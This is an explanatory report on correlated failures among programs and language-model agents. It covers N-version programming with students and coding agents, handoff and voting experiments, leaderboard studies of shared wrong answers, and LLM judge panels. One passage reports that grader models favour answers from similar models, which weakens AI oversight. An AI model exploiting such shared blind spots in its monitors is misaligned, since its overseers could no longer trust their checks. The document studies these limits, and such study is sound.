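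Critics also objected that UCLA had obtained different results. In an experiment with six versions in six languages, the UCLA team found only one identical pair among the 82 faults it removed before accepting the programs. But a vote compares outputs, and programs with different faults can be wrong on the same input. The team published no failure rates and did not test for independence. Its specification ran to 64 pages, against six for the missile program, and prescribed algorithms and intermediate values, which left the programmers less room to differ. Meanwhile, a NASA group under David Eckhardt, whose theory had predicted the result of the missile program experiment, collected the same kind of data on 20 programs from four universities. The group, which included one of the critics, also rejected independence.

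Mark Joseph, one of the former students, objected to the definition of failure. He argued that a vote gives a wrong result only if a majority makes the same error, because three different wrong answers produce no majority. Knight and Leveson also count a system as having failed if it gives no answer when one is needed. Which definition is right depends on how the system is used. A flight controller must act at once, but a purchasing firm whose three agents give three readings of a clause can stop and ask a lawyer, so disagreement among wrong agents is much less dangerous for the firm than agreement.

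The critics were right that a small exercise with students could not measure how professionally built programs fail together, and Knight and Leveson had limited their conclusion to the one application. However, the critics had no data showing that a stricter process makes joint failures rarer. The experiment provided one clear counterexample, which is enough to refute the general assumption that programs written separately fail independently.

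### The same experiment with coding agents

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026) gave the original specification to 23 AI coding agents. Each agent combined a model with a harness, the software that lets the model edit and run code. The agents used five harnesses, including Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and Cursor, and each agent wrote the program once in Pascal, once in Python and once in Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed 200 tests and entered the experiment. Of the other 21, twelve did not produce the required program, five crashed immediately and four gave a wrong answer.

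On a million random inputs, two or more of the 48 programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 times that would be expected if the programs failed independently. One program failed on 10,469 inputs and is involved in about 85 of the 115 expected joint failures, so it is misleading to compare this excess with the larger, tenfold excess among the students. The 13 Pascal programs alone had 419 joint failures, when fewer than three would be expected under independence.

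In 87 of the 158 pairs in which both programs failed at least once and came from different harnesses, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs. The same was true of 81 of the 146 such pairs written in different programming languages.

Most of the faulty programs had trouble with two conditions that test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many of them calculated the circle that passes through all three points. If the points form an obtuse triangle, a smaller circle with the longest side as its diameter also contains them, so the programs could report that the points did not fit when they did.

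Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. That explanation doesn't seem to fit the circle mistake, which is an error in geometry. The specification was ambiguous in two other conditions, where it left open how to compare an angle with a threshold, but fewer programs failed there. This matters to a firm because clarifying an ambiguous rule can stop several agents from misreading it, but may not help if their models all make the same mistake in applying it.

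### How to read 11,844 perfect votes

Ron and colleagues tested voting in every possible group of three programs. Mean failures per million inputs fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for voting groups, and 11,844 of the 17,296 groups never failed. They call their results the strongest evidence so far that the technique is useful with coding agents.

The 11,844 figure is less impressive because 27 of the 48 programs never failed on their own. The 10,296 groups with at least two of these programs were certain to have a correct majority. Of the other 7,000 groups, where a wrong majority was possible, 1,548 (22%) never failed. A single program picked at random had a 56% chance of never failing, compared with 68% for a random group of three.

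A single program also explains much of the lower mean. It failed on 10,469 inputs, which is 56% of all failures, and without it the other 47 programs average 173. Voting works well against an isolated bad program like this one, because two sound programs outvote it, but it did little about the circle mistake. The groups that failed did so on 416 inputs on average, and none failed on more than 419, which suggests that in nearly all of them two members with the same mistake outvoted the third on the same inputs.

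| | Students' programs | Coding agents' programs |
|---|---|---|
| Programs in the experiment | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Mean failures per million, one program | 702 | 387 |
| Mean failures per million, vote of three | 37 | 131 |

The agents wrote better programs than the students, but votes among the agents' programs did worse than votes among the students'. Voting cut failures by a factor of 19 for the students and 3 for the agents. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different test inputs and reference programs, but it fits the fact that the students' failures coincided in part, while many of the agents' coincided completely.

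A single good source might have worked better than a vote. None of the eleven admitted programs from OpenAI Codex failed, so a vote among them would have had nothing to correct. But Ron and colleagues used only one problem, and each combination of harness, model and language produced only one program, so a firm could not safely conclude that Codex programs fail independently or that they would do as well on another task.

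### How much of the expected gain voting delivers

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) is a much broader study. The researchers had twelve models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, using three kinds of prompt: a plain request, a request to reason step by step, and a request for an unconventional solution. They excluded problems that were too easy or too hard to show interesting differences, and discarded the 41% of programs that failed any of three basic tests.

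The researchers compared the number of failures two programs shared with the number expected by chance. For example, if two programs each fail a random three of ten tests, they share 0.9 failures on average. About 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than expected by chance. On edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows, the figure was 72%.

They then measured how much this overlap reduces the benefit of redundancy. For each group of programs, they calculated how much a vote would improve on the members' average reliability if failures were independent. Actual votes among three programs achieved 0.43 of that improvement, and votes among five achieved 0.44. Average reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.91 for a vote among five, whereas independent failures would have given roughly 0.95.

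| What the programs in a vote of three have in common | Share of the independent gain if they share it | Share if they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Programming language | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Kind of prompt | 0.41 | 0.44 |

With five programs from one model, the share fell to 0.24. All twelve models achieved more of the possible gain when combined with other models than with further samples of their own. Changing the prompt made little difference, even when it asked for an unusual approach. This suggests that a firm may not make its reviewer much more independent by giving the same model a different role and instructions.

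Votes of five programs from one model had an average raw reliability of 0.94, compared with 0.91 for mixed votes, which seems to contradict this. But strong models had more programs left after the basic tests, so they formed more of the single-model groups. Those votes did well because the individual programs were good, and voting added little.

Mixing models is also no substitute for using a strong one. The most reliable pair, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-OSS 120B, reached 0.97, while GPT-OSS 120B alone reached 0.98. The pair whose failures overlapped least, GPT-OSS 120B and Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 0.59 of the gain expected from independent failures in votes of three and 0.69 in votes of five. A model that fails in different cases from its partner can still fail often enough to make the vote less reliable.

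Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 faulty programs by hand. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same flaw. They used only totals, such as the grid's dimensions, although the task depended on how values were arranged on the grid. Counting shared failures can therefore miss a shared cause, and a new set of inputs might make those programs fail together.

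One limitation is that the calculation of joint failures expected by chance treats the tests within each category as equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee showed that if some are harder, even programs with nothing else in common will fail together more often than this predicts. This matters when deciding whether to pay for another model, because a different model may find the same tests hard. It doesn't affect how far to trust a vote, since a joint failure does the same harm whatever its cause. The study also left out the largest models of its time, and today's strongest models are well ahead of those it tested.

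### Two agents in a handoff

Programs are easy to compare because they produce fixed outputs, but an organisation also needs to know whether one agent can check another's work. Bhardwaj and two colleagues, who all describe themselves as independent researchers, tested this by varying how much two agents had in common. They preregistered the experiment, recording their hypotheses, sample sizes and main analysis before collecting the results, and released the plan with the code.

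In the main experiment, one agent handled a short retail or financial task and passed its work to a second agent. The tasks included adding up orders, applying refund rules, enforcing transaction limits and screening names against a watchlist. Ordinary code checked whether each agent had met its requirements, so no AI judge could introduce errors. The first agent always ran on Mistral Small 24B. The second ran on the same model, on the smaller Ministral 8B from the same vendor, or on Google's Gemma 3 12B. Each of the three pairings performed 6,000 tasks, which Bhardwaj and colleagues call missions, for a total of 18,000.

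When both agents used the same model, the first failed on 39.4% of missions and the second on 37.2%. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed on 14.6% of missions, but both failed on 36.3%. At least one agent failed on 2,418 missions, and both failed on 2,177 (90%) of those. With independent failures, that share would have been about 24%.

| Model of the second agent | Both failed | Only the first failed | Only the second failed | Neither failed | Overlap |
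|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B (same model) | 2,177 | 189 | 52 | 3,582 | 90.0% |
| Ministral 8B (same vendor) | 2,289 | 66 | 757 | 2,888 | 73.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B (different vendor) | 1,987 | 289 | 225 | 3,499 | 79.4% |

Using a different model for the second agent reduced the overlap, but most of it remained. With Gemma as the second agent, the overlap was 79.4%, compared with the 23% expected if the agents failed independently. Much of the joint failure must therefore have causes other than a shared model, such as missions that were hard for all these models or bad work passed from the first agent to the second.

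Some of the joint failures behind the 90% figure may be cascades, because a poor answer handed over by the first agent can spoil the second agent's input. To see whether common causes also contribute, Bhardwaj and colleagues ran smaller experiments in which agents received the same mission separately and never saw one another's output. Pairs of agents on Mistral Small still had an overlap of about 83% to 85% when working side by side in groups of three, which cascades cannot explain. Substituting a different model again reduced the association significantly.

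The groups of three also provided a control, because the experimenters changed the model of one agent and left the other two on Mistral Small throughout. If a temporarily slow server or harder missions had caused the difference between the arrangements, the unchanged pair should have shifted as well. It did not shift in any of fifteen comparisons, which strengthens the case that changing the model caused the difference.

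### Why two measures rank the vendors differently

In the table, the overlap is lower for two models from the same vendor than for two from different vendors. Taken at face value, this means that buying from a second vendor makes joint failure more likely. The phi coefficient (φ), the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to yes-or-no outcomes, gives the same ranking, with 0.92 for the same model, 0.75 for the same vendor and 0.82 for different vendors.

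Both measures depend on how often each agent fails as well as on whether they fail together. Ministral 8B, the weakest of the three models, failed on 3,046 missions, while its partner failed on 2,355. If Ministral had failed on every mission where its partner failed, the overlap would have been 2,355 out of 3,046, or 77.3%, so the actual 73.6% was close to the maximum. Gemma and its partner failed at nearly equal rates, so their overlap could have reached 97.2%.

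The odds ratio avoids this ceiling. It divides the second agent's odds of failing when the first fails by its odds of failing when the first succeeds. For two agents on the same model, those odds are 2,177 to 189 and 52 to 3,582. After a small correction that keeps the calculation defined when a count is zero, the ratio is 784. It is 131 for the two models from one vendor and 107 for models from different vendors, a difference that could be due to chance.

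A firm needs the overlap to know how many of its first agent's failures the second agent also commits, while a researcher needs something like the odds ratio to know whether two agents' failures are associated after accounting for how often each agent fails.

Even odds ratios can mislead when the agents are much more reliable. In an additional experiment, Bhardwaj and colleagues put Grok 4.5 in the first position and kept Mistral Small in the second. Grok failed on 1.7% of missions, and the overlap fell to 29%. Yet the odds ratio was about twice that of the same-model pair, because Mistral Small failed on all 33 missions where Grok failed. The researchers rightly warn against ranking this pair with the others, since the estimate rests on so few failures.

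Bhardwaj and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that association would fall in two steps, once when the model changed and again when the vendor changed. Only the first step appeared consistently. They disclose that they chose to emphasise the odds ratio after seeing the results. The measure named in their plan, a version of Kendall's τ, also fell significantly between the same-model and different-vendor arrangements.

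The result on vendors is weak evidence for a firm choosing suppliers. The experiment included only one substitute from the same vendor and one from another. Both differed from the original model in both ability and training, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effects of a different way of thinking from those of a different level of skill. Two models with the same failure rate but different training would make a better test. The models were also mid-sized, and each answer could be at most 160 tokens, a little over a hundred words.

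### A guarantee that does not assume independence

Bhardwaj and colleagues also worked out what reliability a firm can safely promise for a group of agents when it does not know how their failures are related. Their reliability certificate is the worst-case calculation from the previous section, with an allowance for limited data.

For four agents, the firm measures how often each agent, each pair and each group of three succeeds, which gives fourteen rates. It puts a margin of error around each rate, wide enough that all fourteen margins hold at once with 95% confidence. It then takes the lowest chance of joint success that fits within those margins.

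The guaranteed minimum of 41.2% in the previous section came from 717 missions by four agents on one model. All four succeeded on 53.3% of those missions. The guaranteed minimum is lower because it assumes nothing about how the agents' failures are related. A firm that has run all four agents on the same missions can get a tighter guarantee by counting their joint successes. The certificate is useful when the firm has tested only smaller groups together.

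Bhardwaj and colleagues also simulated the earlier example in which a standard statistical model overstates the chance that three agents all succeed. A 95% lower bound should be at or below the true value in at least 95% of trials. The model's bound was that low in 36% of trials with 250 missions and in 1% of trials with 2,000. The certificate was at or below the true value in every trial.

A second kind of certificate suits a firm that watches results as they arrive and wants to stop as soon as they look good. The method resembles betting, from a starting stock of one unit of imaginary money, against the claim that the group succeeds at most 80% of the time. With one suitable stake, each success multiplies the money by 1.125 and each failure halves it. If the true success rate is exactly 80%, the money does not grow on average, because 0.8 × 1.125 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1. The chance that it ever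 reaches the threshold of 20 units is at most one in twenty, however often the firm looks. A run of 26 successes from the start is enough to reach it. In 8,000 simulated sequences at exactly 80%, no more than 4.7% reached the threshold at any of six stakes.

The agents may depend on one another in any way, but the bet assumes that, if the claim being tested is true, the chance of success on the next mission never exceeds 80% given everything seen so far. Both certificates apply only to the mix of tasks, model versions and arrangement of agents that the firm tested. The calculation for the first certificate doubles in size with each added agent, so it suits groups of four much better than groups of fifty.

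### A small study with no joint failures

*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, November 2026) reported a result that seems to be evidence against models failing together. GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the small model Qwen2.5-VL 3B read images of official web pages and extracted the hazard codes for nine chemical substances. Each model read each page ten times, and 267 of the 270 calls gave usable results. GPT-5 mini never failed, Gemini failed seven times, and Qwen failed thirty times. If failures were independent, Gemini and Qwen would be expected to both fail on about three occasions, but they never did.

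The lack of joint failures is weaker evidence about correlation than the repeated readings make it seem, because it depends on a single substance. All seven of Gemini's failures concerned one substance, and all thirty of Qwen's concerned three others. No model failed on the two substances with a single hazard code, which leaves seven where failures occurred or might have. If Gemini's difficult substance had been picked at random from those seven, there would have been a 4/7 (57%) chance that it was not one of Qwen's three. Had it been one of them, the study would have found seven joint failures instead of none, because Qwen failed on every reading of those substances.

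Voting corrected 36 of the 37 individual failures. In the remaining case, a server error removed Gemini's answer. The voting rule then required the other two models to agree, so the vote could not correct Qwen's omission of a code for acetone. Tunctürk and colleagues also calculated that if the voting program itself failed on 5% of tasks, the vote would lose most of its advantage over Gemini, the middle performer of the three models. As with the contest programs, the vote did not clearly beat the best model alone.

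### From test pairs to working organisations

An experimenter can test whether a model affects joint failure by changing one agent's model and keeping everything else the same. Records from working organisations rarely allow this test, because firms that switch models tend to change their instructions, tools and workload at the same time. The handoff experiment comes closest to isolating the effect of a shared model. The work with students and coding agents addressed a different question, and shows that separately written programs do not necessarily fail independently, even when their writers never communicate.

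The sizes of the effects are much harder to carry over. A firm is unlikely to deploy agents that fail on four missions in ten, and in the experiment with Grok the overlap was very different when the first agent rarely failed. The experimenters also chose tasks with answers that code could check. In the purchasing firm, nobody may know the correct reading of a payment clause until a supplier disputes it, so an error shared by the writer and the reviewer can go uncounted for months.

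The test agents had few of the ways to recover from errors that an organisation can provide. They did not ask a colleague, look up a disputed rule or hand an unusual case to a person. Such steps could stop agents from failing together in cases where they did so in the laboratory. They could also create new joint failures, for example if every agent consulted the same outdated rulebook. In most of these experiments, simple code counted the votes. Many firms instead use another model to choose between conflicting answers, and that model may share the agents' errors.

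A firm can run a similar test on its own agents. It could plant known errors in a few hundred old contracts, give them to both the reviewer and a possible replacement, and record which errors each one misses and which both miss. Planted errors may be easier to catch than the writer's own, so the sample should also include real mistakes that earlier reviews missed.

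## Measurements of whether different models make the same mistakes

The handoff experiment used three models, too few to tell whether using models from several developers makes agents fail more independently. Public leaderboards, which put the same questions to every model and rank the scores, cover hundreds. Some also publish each model's answers, which show whether two models got the same question wrong and whether they gave the same wrong answer.

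### Agreement on wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions from the leaderboard of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, and 71 models on 14,042 questions from Helm, Stanford University's leaderboard. For each pair of models, it counted how often the two chose the same wrong option when both were wrong.

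On Helm, when both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question has three wrong options, so picking among them at random would give 33%. On Hugging Face, where most questions have nine wrong options, the average pair agreed on 42%, against 13% by chance. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on Helm agreed more often than they would by chance.

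One pair of models on Helm, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between the two. If a firm had bought a drafting agent from one company and a reviewing agent from the other, the second agent would have added almost nothing, at least on questions like these.

Random choice is a weak baseline because some wrong options attract more answers than others. Suppose one option attracts 70% of all wrong answers and the other two attract 15% each. When two models that err independently are both wrong, they would then agree 0.7² + 2 × 0.15² = 53.5% of the time. The gap between the 33% expected from random choice and the observed 60% therefore overstates how much the models have in common beyond having read the same question.

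Differences between pairs are more informative. Kim and colleagues used a regression to estimate how agreement varies with the models' developer, design and accuracy.

| Characteristic of the pair | Added agreement on Hugging Face (percentage points) | Added agreement on Helm (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | 6.6 | 2.2 |
| Same base architecture | 7.6 | not available |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | 5.0 | 13.5 |

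Sharing a developer makes two models' mistakes only slightly more similar. On Helm, two models of average accuracy from different companies gave the same wrong answer to about 60% of the questions they both got wrong. Higher accuracy had a much larger effect on Helm, so a firm that buys the best model from each of two companies may get a pair whose mistakes are more alike than those of two mediocre models from the same company.

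### More accurate models share more of their errors

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar result with a different measure. Two models that are each right 90% of the time must often agree, simply because both are usually right. Their measure, called CAPA, therefore compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected from two independent models of the same accuracy:

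CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A value of 0 means the models agree no more than independent ones would, and 1 means they always agree. CAPA uses the probability a model assigns to each option, not only its top choice. If one model splits 51 to 49 between two options and another splits 49 to 51, they therefore count as agreeing about half the time, even though their top choices differ.

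Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. The more accurate groups made more similar mistakes, a trend that a shared developer therefore cannot explain. They also checked whether hard questions could explain it, but mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions. The trend was stronger among models trained further to follow instructions.

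Some of the rise could occur because some wrong options are more plausible than others. CAPA's expected agreement assumes that wrong answers are spread evenly over the wrong options, as do the chance figures on the leaderboards. Kim and colleagues point out that some wrong answers are closer to the truth and may attract better models. If two strong models have both ruled out the implausible options, they can only err by choosing a plausible one, which makes them more likely to give the same wrong answer.

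Strong models also fail less often, so they can share a larger fraction of their errors than weaker models and still fail together less. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) separates the effect of how often models fail from the effect of how much their errors overlap. It uses the earlier formula for the chance that two agents both fail, extended to models with different error rates.

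Two models that each err on 20% of questions, with a correlation of 0.3 between their errors, both err on 8.8% of questions. Two better models that each err on 5%, with a correlation of 0.6, both err on 3.1%. The purchasing firm would be safer with the better pair. But the reviewer in that pair would catch only 38% of the writer's errors, compared with 56% in the weaker pair, so the firm would get less for the money it spends on review.

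The same formula explains why using models from different developers can reduce correlation without improving safety much. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models from five families on true and false claims. They trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to read a verdict from each model's internal activity, and compared those verdicts rather than the models' written answers. With one kind of probe, the correlation between errors was 0.36 for pairs within a family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for pairs from different families, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%. With another kind of probe, that share was slightly higher for pairs from different families, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%.

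Two families contributed only one model each, and those models were less accurate than average, which made the mixed pairs look worse. Without them, the mixed pairs were about a percentage point better with the first probe and no better with the second. Individual pairs varied much more: the share of false claims that both models accepted ranged from 0.5% to 29%. A firm would learn more by testing the pair it means to use than by checking who made each model.

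In written answers, errors are again only slightly more correlated within model families than across them. In Chen (2026), *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, 15 newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, had an average error correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.46 across them on a mixed set of questions. On a harder set, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38.

Similar errors also distort how one model grades another's work. Goel and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B grade written answers from other models. It accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama scored 51% on the multiple-choice version of the test and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%. All nine grader models gave higher grades to models similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for the accuracy of the model being graded.

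### Twenty firms and one pile of applications

Kim and colleagues also studied a case in which the agents belong to different organisations. They had 20 models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, then used the ratings to simulate a market in which every firm is filling the same kind of job and interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a model drawn from the 20, about 20% got no interview. If all the firms had used one model, they would have interviewed the same quarter and rejected the other 75%.

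The 20% figure measures shared judgements, which may not be errors. Some applicants may be unsuited to the job, and firms that judged perfectly would all reject the same 75%. The simulation also lets one applicant take up interviews at every firm. When Kim and colleagues instead let each firm hire one person, the applicants who found work got jobs they ranked higher if all firms used the same model, as economic models of shared hiring algorithms predict. The firms hired best when they used the latest models from five companies. Those models were more alike than models picked at random, but more accurate.

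### Nine judges worth about two votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how correlated errors affect a voting panel of language models. The nine judges came from seven developers: GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Each judge read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither.

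For every pair of sentences, 100 people had already given their own answer. Kohli treated the most common answer as correct and any other as an error. The items were split equally between those on which people largely agreed, those in the middle and those on which they were most divided, so the test was fairly hard. The judges' error rates ranged from 28% to 36%.

The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. Nine judges with that correlation are equivalent to 2.18 independent ones under the formula for the effective number of agents, and adding more equally correlated judges could not raise that number above 2.6. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge, Qwen3-32B, was right on 71.8%.

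Kohli used a simulation to estimate how accurate the panel would have been if its judges had been independent. Each simulated judge made each kind of mistake as often as its real counterpart did on easy, medium and hard items, but its votes did not depend on the others'. The simulated majority was right about 94% of the time, 22 percentage points more than the real panel. When all nine real judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for the simulated judges.

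The judges' errors could also be correlated because everyone does worse on hard items. To test this, Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items on which people had disagreed to a similar extent. This kept the effect of difficulty but removed any other link between judges, and the average correlation fell to 0.06. Even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.67 votes.

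These checks show that items confusing to people do not explain most of the correlation. They cannot rule out that items people find easy but language models find hard explain it. In Eckhardt and Lee's theory, that kind of difficulty causes joint failures just as any other kind does, and a firm whose agents all run on language models is exposed to it.

Ambiguous labels in the answer key could also explain some of the correlation. On 51 items, all nine judges were wrong, but on average 35% of the annotators had given the panel's answer, so some of these errors look like defensible minority readings. Kohli therefore ran the panel on a second task with more definite answers, choosing the better of two AI-written responses. The panel was right 92.7% of the time and its best member 95.5%, but the nine judges were worth only 1.99 independent votes, so ambiguous labels cannot be the main cause of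 the correlation.

Using judges from different developers barely reduced the correlation between their errors. The correlation was 0.437 for the two OpenAI judges and 0.435 for the two Llama judges, compared with an average of 0.389 for judges from different developers. The three most similar pairs all combined judges from different developers, with Claude and Gemini the closest at 0.603. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven developers, the panel was worth 1.93 independent votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

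Kohli reports that human annotators are equivalent to 5.79 independent votes on the same items, but this figure is not directly comparable with the models' 2.18. For each item, Kohli drew ten answers from the pooled human responses and treated the annotators as interchangeable, rather than having the same nine people answer all 1,000 items. Ten voters equivalent to 5.79 independent ones have a correlation of about 0.08, and nine voters with that correlation would be equivalent to about 5.5. The scoring also favoured people. The correct answer to each item was the annotators' own most common answer, so they could not all be wrong on any item, whereas the models were all wrong on 51. The real gap between people and models is therefore probably smaller than these figures suggest.

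### A vote on Colombian law, and faulty questions

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, October 2026) tested 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, on work closer to the purchasing firm's. The models answered 305 legal questions with four options each, without internet access. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

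That figure is hard to interpret because its description fits more than one calculation. If it is the share of pairs of wrong models that chose the same wrong option, random choice would give 33%. If it is the share of wrong models that chose the most popular wrong option, random choice would give more than 33%, and any question that only one model missed would score 100%.

A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro alone was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. Weak models explain part of the gap between the vote and Gemini, since the 15 models averaged only 74.6% and the vote beat 11 of them. But 15 independent voters with that average would produce a correct majority about 98% of the time, so weak models alone cannot explain why the vote reached only 84.3%.

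Manrique and colleagues also grouped the models by how often they gave the same answer. The strongest models clustered together regardless of developer, with Claude Opus closer to Gemini than to Claude Sonnet. This is only limited evidence of shared errors, because the measure also counts shared right answers. Gemini and Opus scored high enough that they had to agree on at least 77% of the questions, even if they had no mistakes in common.

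Some of the questions that models missed together were unfair or faulty. Among the ten hardest, two asked about an official resolution that the prompt did not include, and one concerned a court ruling too recent for the models' training data. Another had an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)". Failures on such questions are weak evidence about a model's judgement. However, the vote was wrong on about 48 questions, so the ten hardest can account for only some of its errors.

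Answer keys are most likely to be faulty on questions where models agree most strongly on an answer marked wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) examined 37 models on a test of more than 12,000 questions. On seven questions, at least 36 of the models chose the same option that the key marked wrong. For six of the seven, either the key was wrong or more than one option was correct.

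Bradley considered these cases exceptional, and the rest of the data supports that view. Every pair of models had at least 994 questions that both got wrong, and every pair chose the same wrong option on those questions more often than chance would predict. Seven faulty questions are too few to explain that. The models were also not usually unanimous on the 160 questions that all 37 missed. The share choosing the most popular wrong option ranged from about 23%, roughly what chance predicts, to 100%.

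Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some shared errors without an answer key. They gave models a claim and its opposite separately, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". One of the two must be false, so if both models accept both claims, they share an error. The researchers used the models' written answers and corrected for a tendency to say yes.

On three datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims accepted by a typical pair of models were false according to the answer keys. Without the keys, contradictions in the models' answers were enough to show that at least 2% to 11% were false. On simple factual statements, where the key has almost no mistakes, fewer than 3% of the accepted claims were false. A firm could run the same check by asking its writer and reviewer agents, in separate requests, whether a contract allows early termination and whether it does not. The check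 misses cases where both agents are wrong but consistent.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) uses a better chance baseline, which accounts for tempting wrong options and faulty answer keys. The study covers 38 models from 20 providers. For each pair, it uses the wrong answers of the other 36 models to estimate how often two wrong answers to the same question would coincide. If an option is tempting, or is correct but marked wrong, the other models choose it too, and the expected agreement rises. A mistake common to all the models also becomes part of the baseline, so the method can identify pairs that are unusually alike but cannot measure how much all the models have in common.

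None of these studies adjusted its main comparison for all four alternative explanations.

| Study | Accuracy | Hard questions | Tempting wrong options | Faulty answer keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No |
| Goel and colleagues | Yes | Checked separately, small effect | No | No |
| Kohli | Yes | Yes, as judged by human disagreement | Partly, through each judge's usual mistakes | Checked with a second task |
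| Manrique and colleagues | No | No | No | Inspected the ten hardest questions |
| Tieman and Markou | Yes | No | Yes | Largely |
| Gorbett and colleagues | Yes | No | Does not arise with true-or-false claims | Yes, for contradictions |

### When models have to write their own answers

Most of these tests were multiple choice, which distorts the results in two opposite ways. With only three wrong options, models that answer incorrectly will often pick the same wrong option by chance. But among dozens of models, at least one is likely to guess the right option, so they are rarely all wrong.

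Chen tested the second effect on 79 graduate-level science questions. The models never all missed the same question when they chose from four options, but they all missed ten (12.7%) when they wrote their own answers. Average accuracy was 66% with options and 51% without. Five models graded the written answers, and graders can share errors too, so the 12.7% is less certain than a count based on exact answers.

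Code can check answers to mathematics and programming problems. Chen gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models, including GPT-5.5, from 21 providers, and every model failed on 17 of them (5.2%). A standard statistical model fitted to the correlation between each pair of models predicted that all 67 would fail on 2.3%, less than half the observed rate. On a set of 63 hard programming problems, all 18 models tested failed on five. Some of the problems that every model failed may be faulty, given what Bradley found.

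Chen counted models as failing together even when their wrong answers differed. Differing wrong answers do less harm than matching ones, and they are rarer on multiple-choice tests than they would be in written work.

The letters attached to answer options can also create spurious agreement between models. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together, after accounting for differences in overall skill. The largest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters. It followed the letters when Ali rotated the options, and it depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, compared GPT and Claude models while accounting for each model's own answering habits. In a small exploratory test, models of the two smaller sizes still chose the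 same wrong answers more often than those habits would predict.

### What a second developer adds

Adding a model from another developer can make a majority vote less accurate if that model is weaker than the one the firm already has. Chen formed all 455 possible groups of three from 15 models. On a hard set of questions, the majority vote was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the group's best model, because two weaker models could outvote it.

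Chen got a different result with six models of similar accuracy. Errors in repeated answers from the best single model had a correlation of 0.80, compared with 0.42 for errors from different models. The improvement in accuracy was small, however. Three different models beat three answers from the best model by 2.7 points on average, with gains of 1 to 5 points depending on how Chen divided the questions. On mathematics, the gain was 2 points and could have been due to chance.

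Tieman and Markou looked for a way to choose models that differ in useful ways, without needing questions with known answers. They collected replies to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well two models' replies compressed together as computer files. Replies with a similar structure compress better together. They repeated the measurement with the characters in random order to remove the effects of the replies' length and which characters they used.

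Pairs of models whose replies differed more in structure tended to share fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated tests, though the average correlation was a modest −0.22. Differences in meaning did not show the same relationship once Tieman and Markou accounted for structure. They then picked the 200 most varied groups of five models. In these groups, the majority gave a wrong answer to 11.4 questions in 100, about a tenth fewer than the 12.7 in groups of equally capable models.

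Tieman and Markou think the gain was small partly because there was little variety to choose from, even across 20 providers. They suspect that developers have converged on similar training data, designs and methods, and that some may have trained their models on the output of other developers' models.

Their set of models, which includes GPT-5.6, is the most recent in any of these measurements, and none of the studies covers models released in the autumn of 2026. The evidence that shared errors increase with accuracy comes mainly from the two leaderboard studies of 2025, so it is uncertain how far the trend has continued. All these models answered without tools or other agents. When agents work together, one agent's output becomes another's input. Tieman and Markou expect that this could compound the tendencies the models share, but they have not tested it.

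## Laboratory groups of identical agents making the same choices

Agents that share a model can harm a group without making any error. Suppose ten buying agents each need a part by Friday, and each orders from the supplier with the fastest delivery. Every order is sensible, but the supplier can fill only four, so six agents go without while a slightly slower supplier has parts to spare.

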